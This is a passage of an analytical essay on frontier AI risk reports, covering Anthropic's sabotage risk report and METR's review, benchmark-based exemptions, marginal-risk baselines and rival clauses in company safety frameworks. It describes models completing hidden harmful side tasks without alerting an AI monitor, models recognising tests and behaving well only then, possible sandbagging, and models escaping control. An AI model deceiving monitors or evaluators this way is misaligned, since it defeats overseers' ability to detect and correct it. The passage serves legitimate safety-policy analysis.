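This list covers more than the Code's three conditions. An unchanged model can fall outside the scope because people have started using such models differently. The report also allows some growth in capability, which the Code mostly doesn't.

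Drift counts differently under two of the limits. The fivefold limit applies to each step, so two successive fourfold scale-ups would satisfy it, even though the second model would be 16 times the scale of the original. The limit on reasoning always uses Opus 4 as the baseline, and a model scaled up that much would almost certainly exceed it. With only the fivefold limit, Anthropic could have used the same report for a long series of models.

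Anthropic applied the list to three models that it had released before finishing the report. It judged that the report covered Opus 4.1, after a lighter audit found no greater cause for concern than with Opus 4, but that extending it to Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 would take at least minor revisions. A company that defines the scope of its own report has an incentive to define it broadly, so Anthropic deserves credit for a scope that excluded two of the three models.

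The report also supports its conclusion about Opus 4 itself by comparing it with the previous model, Sonnet 3.7, from which it differed only moderately. Very large numbers of people had used Sonnet 3.7, and researchers had spent at least several person-years looking for signs of harmful goals in it, without finding a viable attempt at any of the kinds of sabotage that concerned Anthropic. If Opus 4 was only moderately different from a model with that record, it was unlikely to be capable of sophisticated deception that nobody had noticed. Anthropic called this partial reassurance and combined it with direct tests.

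One of those tests shows the limits of the argument. Each model had to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without arousing the suspicion of an AI monitor. When the models could reason privately, Opus 4, the newer model, succeeded in 26% of attempts and Sonnet 3.7 in 16%. When the monitor could read the reasoning each model did before acting, Sonnet 3.7 succeeded in 11% of attempts and Opus 4 in none, because Opus 4 kept mentioning the side task. Which model was more dangerous therefore depended on whether the monitor could read that reasoning, even though Anthropic considered the two models fairly similar.

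### METR's review

Anthropic asked METR to review the unredacted version of the report. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4 was very low, that Opus 4.1 was within the report's scope, and that the risk would be low for any other model within that scope.

They were less satisfied with how Anthropic used the continuity argument. Anthropic based its claim that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks on test results, informal observations and the model's resemblance to earlier ones, but it didn't make clear how much weight each carried. If the claim rests mostly on test results, a company can check whether it holds for the next model by repeating the tests, but if it rests mostly on resemblance, the case for each new model depends on the case for the one before.

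METR also disputed part of Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic thought Opus 4 would have gained little by pretending to be less capable, because people would then trust it with less. METR replied that a model with harmful goals might still do this to mislead researchers about longer-term trends while it waited for a better opportunity. The continuity argument depends on those trends being genuine.

Two of METR's more serious concerns were about whether Anthropic would notice harmful goals. Opus 4 might recognise tests without mentioning this in its reasoning, and its training might have discouraged it from revealing harmful reasoning. Anthropic at first told METR that this training pressure was negligible, but after investigating further found that it might not have been. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective compute had grown between models, which were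 part of the evidence that the step to Opus 4 was small.

These concerns didn't change METR's conclusion, partly because of Opus 4's limited abilities and partly because of "experience with previous models", so METR also relied on continuity. That was reasonable for a model that made frequent obvious mistakes, but limited ability becomes a weaker reason with each generation.

Anthropic wrote a separate risk report for a later model, Opus 4.6, instead of extending the 2025 one. Anthropic still treats resemblance as evidence, since another of its reports has an appendix on that model's continuity with past models. METR (2026) reviewed the Opus 4.6 report and mentioned weeks of use without major incidents, which is a kind of evidence available only after release.

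### When similar scores hide different risks

A benchmark tests what a model can do under set conditions. Suppose an old model can only answer questions, while a new one with identical scores can also run programs and send emails by itself. The old model could draft a fraudulent message for someone, but the new one could carry out the whole fraud.

This ought to count as a materially different scenario under the Code. But a careless company could miss it, because the condition about known differences covers only capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. It leaves out what the Code calls "affordances", such as access to tools, although the Code elsewhere lists changes in affordances as a reason to reassess a model.

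Wider access can increase risk even if the model and its tools stay the same. Suppose one user in 10 million would use the model for a serious attack. With 5 million users, the company should expect 0.5 attacks, and with 100 million it should expect 10. The Code notes that some risks grow with the number of users, but a benchmark score doesn't depend on how many people will use the model. If the company also lets people download the new model, it can't monitor how they use their copies.

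Changes in training are harder to detect. Anthropic warns that even a small amount of fine-tuning can significantly change a model's behavior, which is why its report requires a new audit for nearly every new model. A company might fine-tune a model to be more persistent at long tasks and find that it also ignores instructions to stop. Its scores on questions about biology or computer security might not change. The Code's benchmark condition covers only capabilities, so the company would have to look for this kind of change separately.

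Models that recognise tests could undermine the comparison altogether. Suppose the reference model never recognises a test and misbehaves in 2% of tasks, whether or not anyone is testing it. The new model misbehaves in 4% of real tasks, but it recognises half of the tests and behaves perfectly in those. Its measured rate is:

0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 0% = 2%

The two models look equally safe, although the new one is twice as likely to misbehave in use. Testing it on more tasks would only make the company more confident in the wrong answer. The Code requires companies to use methods that minimise the risk of a model deceiving its evaluators, and METR recommended checking directly whether models can tell a test from ordinary use.

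Anthropic excluded Haiku 4.5 from the scope of its pilot report, citing only the model's greater awareness of being tested. For Sonnet 4.5, it also cited greater capability. Under the Code, a model like Haiku 4.5 could pass every benchmark comparison, and the company would have to rule it out of the exemption because of what it knew about the model's behaviour.

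## Judging an AI model against the risk already in the world

Suppose a company's safeguards stop its AI model from helping people make biological weapons, but a rival's equally capable model will help anyone who asks. A terrorist can use the rival's model instead. The first company's safeguards then cost money and block some honest biologists, and they may not prevent any attacks.

AI companies increasingly assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline:

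marginal risk = R(world with the new model) − R(baseline world)

The EU's exemption for similar models requires a baseline whose risk is acceptable. Marginal risk is measured against whatever risk already exists, so a model's marginal risk can be very low even when the existing risk is very high.

In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider marginal risk a generally sensible measure. It is also easier to estimate than total risk, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence about how likely AI makes them.

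Another argument for judging a model against the risk already in the world is that a careful developer could make the world more dangerous by stopping work alone. If the others carry on, the careless ones may end up with the most capable models, and the careful one may lose its influence and its ability to do safety research.

### The choice of baseline

Suppose the chance of a large biological attack would be 1.0% a year without AI, 1.1% with the best AI models of 2023, and 2.0% with the models now available. A company's new model would raise it to 2.2%. But if a careless rival releases a similar model first, that release would raise the risk to 2.2%, and the company's own model would then raise it only to 2.25%.

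| Baseline | Risk in the baseline world | Risk the new model appears to add |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.0% | 1.2 percentage points |
| The best AI of 2023 | 1.1% | 1.1 points |
| Models now available | 2.0% | 0.2 points |
| Models now available, plus the rival's | 2.2% | 0.05 points |

The same model looks 24 times as dangerous against the first baseline as against the last. The first two figures also include risk that other companies' models have already added. The rival's release makes the company's model look safer, although the world has become more dangerous.

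In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) call a baseline "pre-AI" if it leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by allowing only the technology of 2023. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that companies' safety policies were inconsistent about which baseline they used.

### What company policies say about rivals

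By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published a safety framework. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the frameworks (those of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Some references were slight. Amazon compared its models with "publicly available research or existing tools", which might include other models, while Microsoft named models that anyone can download.

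OpenAI has the most explicit clause. Its *Preparedness Framework* allows it to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and share information to prove that they are. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI introduced it in April 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) said the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

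Staying safer than the rival is a weak condition by itself. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99% of dangerous requests and the rival's stopped 50%, OpenAI could weaken its safeguards to 51% and still be safer. It would then let through 49 dangerous requests in every 100 instead of one. The condition on overall risk should prevent this, but only if OpenAI can estimate that risk and judge sensibly what counts as a meaningful increase.

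Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses two baselines. To decide whether a model could be dangerous if misused, the company compares it with a world without generative AI, so a model isn't ruled safe just because others are equally dangerous. But when deciding whether the risk left after safeguards is acceptable, the company may consider whether other public models are as capable and less well protected.

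For models that could speed up or automate AI research, the framework doesn't list other companies' models among the considerations for release. It still allows Google DeepMind to accept a lower level of security against theft if that matches what others apply to similar models.

Meta's 2025 framework reserved the "critical" level for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning that the catastrophe would not occur without that model. Read literally, this wording meant that two companies could release equally dangerous models and neither would reach the level, because the catastrophe could occur with either one. In April 2026, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* announced a replacement, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The criterion is now whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, which two models can both do. Meta still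 compares each new model with a group of similar ones, including other companies', to anticipate its risks and choose tests.

### Three questions about a rival's model

To justify weaker safeguards, Williams and colleagues explain, a company has to establish three things:

1. The rival's model has crossed the threshold for dangerous capability.
2. The rival's safeguards really are weaker.
3. Lowering the company's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk.

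Companies struggle to judge the capabilities of their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections without having determined whether the model needed them. Companies know much less about their competitors' models. Published test results may be incomplete, use different methods or exaggerate what a model can do. It helps that companies have occasionally tested each other's models. However, a company that wants to cut its costs has a reason to believe a rival's exaggerated claims.

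Safeguards are harder still to compare, because companies keep some of them secret. An outsider who sends a model dangerous requests can see whether it refuses, but not whether the developer monitors accounts or checks users before giving them access. Two companies may also use different methods that work equally well. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work.

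The answer to the third question depends on the type of risk. For deliberate misuse, the argument assumes that criminals know about the unprotected model and can easily switch to it. Suppose 100 people each try to plan an attack with whichever AI model they already use. Ten use the careless rival's model and 60 use the careful company's. If the careful company removes its safeguards, the number who get help rises from 10 to 70, even though the rival's model was already available to all 100.

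Criminals may also gain from using two models together. One might be better at chemistry and the other at finding suppliers, so a second unprotected model could add risk even if criminals already have the first.

Accidents depend on how many people use a model. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second chatbot that does the same will harm its own users, and it is no comfort to them that the first one exists. For loss of control, Williams and colleagues imagine a model with a 1% chance of escaping human control. If a second model has the same chance and the two are independent, the chance that at least one escapes is:

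1 − 0.99² = 1.99%

The second model almost doubles the risk, and two escaped models might also help each other. The argument from rivals is therefore strongest for misuse by well-informed criminals, and very weak for accidents and loss of control. Google DeepMind's framework is consistent with this, since under it the company considers rivals' models for misuse but not when deciding whether to release a model that could automate AI research.

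The chance of a mistake also grows across the three questions. If a company has an independent 80% chance of being right about each, it has only a 51% chance of being right about all three. Keeping safeguards it doesn't need loses the company some money and customers, but other people bear most of the harm if it removes safeguards it does need.

The company might still be liable. Williams and colleagues compare its position to that of the owner of one of five asbestos mines where the same worker was employed, when exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each owner could say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway because of the other mines, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold every owner liable. An AI company that had safeguards and then removed them would also struggle to claim that it couldn't have foreseen the danger.

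Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aircraft manufacturer persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. The French GAME principle compares a new transport system with existing ones, but a system with a poor safety record can't serve as the reference. By contrast, a clause on rivals applies only when the rival's safeguards are poor.

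### Risk creep

The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, warns about moving baselines in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). It describes "risk creep", in which many models each add a little risk and together add a lot. In the example above, ten companies could each release a model that adds 0.2 percentage points. Each model would look almost harmless compared with those already available, but the annual risk of an attack would double from 2% to 4%.

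The same drift can occur in a chain of medical devices, but it is harder to stop with AI models. A medical regulator decides which devices can serve as predicates, while any AI company in the world can raise the baseline risk for all the others by releasing a model recklessly. Williams and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. One company could abandon its safeguards and start a sudden race to the bottom, or the risk could rise gradually without anyone noticing because each decision looks reasonable.

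Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that comparing new models with earlier AI, instead of with people or tools that don't use AI, can gradually make intolerable risks from cyberattacks seem normal. They also criticise undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant" in companies' thresholds. Magic, a developer of coding models, is one of the few exceptions, because its threshold includes a tenfold reduction in an expert attacker's cost of finding new software flaws.

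A fixed baseline prevents risk creep, but the Forum also sees problems with it. A company that held itself to 2023 standards could fall behind less careful competitors, and might not be able to sustain them unless the whole industry did the same. The threat also changes for reasons unrelated to AI. If laboratory equipment becomes cheaper, for example, a biological attack becomes easier whatever any AI company does.

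The Forum suggests that companies could promise to be at least as strict as the current industry standard and share enough information for others to check. That would discourage a company from being less strict than its competitors, but wouldn't help if the current standard were too low.

Alaga and Chen recommend that companies say which kind of baseline they use, disclose more about what affects the risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Reporting both figures would be better still. The 0.2 points would measure the difference one company's decision makes, and the 1.2 points would measure the total danger AI has created. A company might reasonably use the smaller number to decide on a particular safeguard, but a government needs the larger one.

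### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic used to promise that it would not train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, whatever other companies did, but its policy allowed exceptions. The first version, in 2023, allowed weaker restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

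In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and dropped the commitment to pause. The July version (Anthropic, 2026) explains that total risk depends on every developer, and that if one stopped to improve its safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

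The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help someone with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends that the industry have security strong enough to resist the most capable governments. At that stage, Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research and monitor its AI development in detail, but it does not promise to reach the recommended level alone.

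Appendix A sets out what the company will do in three situations. "Highly capable" here means, roughly, that a model could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that AI has doubled the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
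| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table doesn't cover the situation that prompted the change. Suppose three companies have highly capable models, and only two of them, including Anthropic, are careful. If Anthropic has no clear lead, neither commitment to delay applies. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but this leaves the decision to its own judgement at the most dangerous point.

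The policy still uses fixed baselines to recognise danger. One threshold concerns new chemical or biological weapons that could cause a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists the team would "otherwise" need. Anthropic says in a footnote that "otherwise" could mean, for example, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Free models released in 2027 therefore couldn't make a dangerous new model look harmless on this test. Similarly, Anthropic judges whether AI has doubled the pace of progress by comparing that pace with the pace without significant AI help.

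Anthropic also promises to report regularly, in absolute terms, on the risk that remains after its safeguards, even if its own contribution is small. If it goes ahead despite a high industry-wide risk, partly because others would create that risk anyway, it must explain how its models compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. When this reasoning plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve the report. So Anthropic still measures risk in absolute terms, but competitors' behaviour can now determine how it responds.

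### Reactions to the change

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary, Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had three options if it couldn't make a model safe enough. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its extra risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the third option because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. Anthropic's existing safeguards also stayed in place.

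The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive to decide that its models hadn't crossed a threshold, because crossing one would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. Supporters of the new policy can argue that a company will be more honest about danger if honesty doesn't force it to stop.

Critics complained that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was more binding than it was, and some now trust its other commitments less. Williams and Freund agree that a broken promise to pause would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps government action. A report that calls the risk unacceptable but justifies the release will have less effect. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing equally detailed reports.

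Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors were careless. Under the new one, it begins with weaker requirements for future models and strengthens them if it has a clear lead or its competitors are careful. As a result, when nobody knows how careful the competitors are, Anthropic now leans towards going ahead rather than towards caution, as it did before.

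Anthropic faces a real collective-action problem, but any company can say the same. If five developers each believe they are the responsible one, none will stop, and each can cite the other four as the reason. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic should, by its own logic, do more to press for regulation, since rules that applied to every developer would remove the disadvantage of being careful. Without such rules, outside reviewers could at least test a company's claims about its rivals. Anthropic requires outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or when its trust asks for one.

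### Models that anyone can download

Comparison with what is already available is especially appealing for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and the Chinese developer Z.AI published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* for such models. In it, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) reason that releasing a model adds very little risk if it only lets people do what they can already do cheaply with other tools.

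The recommended checks for an open model depend on how it compares with the best closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. An open model that exceeds them would need the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One that equals them would need standard tests, and one well below them would need only lighter checks.

A weakness of this scale is that a closed model's abilities aren't available to everyone. Suppose the best closed model scores 90 on a test of skills useful for cyberattacks, but its developer blocks dangerous requests. The best open model scores 60, and a company plans to release another open model that scores 75. The new model scores well below the closed one, but releasing it would raise the score of the best model that criminals can use without restriction from 60 to 75. The best open model would therefore be a better baseline for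 misuse than the best closed one.

Other parts of the framework partly correct for this. Tse and colleagues want developers to test what an attacker could get out of a model after removing its safeguards, which can take only a little extra training. A skilled team can remove them once and share the modified model with people who have no technical ability. The framework therefore recommends treating an open model as dangerous at a lower capability level than a closed one. It also recommends removing dangerous material from the training data, since attackers can't restore knowledge the model never had, although they can supply the information themselves.

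Open models can also reduce risk. Security teams can run them on their own computers and adapt them to find and fix flaws. Tse and colleagues would therefore set the acceptable level of danger partly by how well a society can withstand attacks, so a release might become acceptable once defences have improved. But a developer would have to predict whether defenders will adapt faster than attackers, since both will get the model at the same time.

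Nobody can withdraw an open model once people have copied it. If a company compares its next model with those already available, the baseline level of risk can therefore rise but hardly ever fall. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases, and recommend that developers periodically review their threshold for release.

They also recommend releasing a risky model in stages, which gives developers a chance to find problems while they can still act on them. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3. It first let selected security partners test the model under controlled conditions, then gave more people access through its own service, and published the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete.
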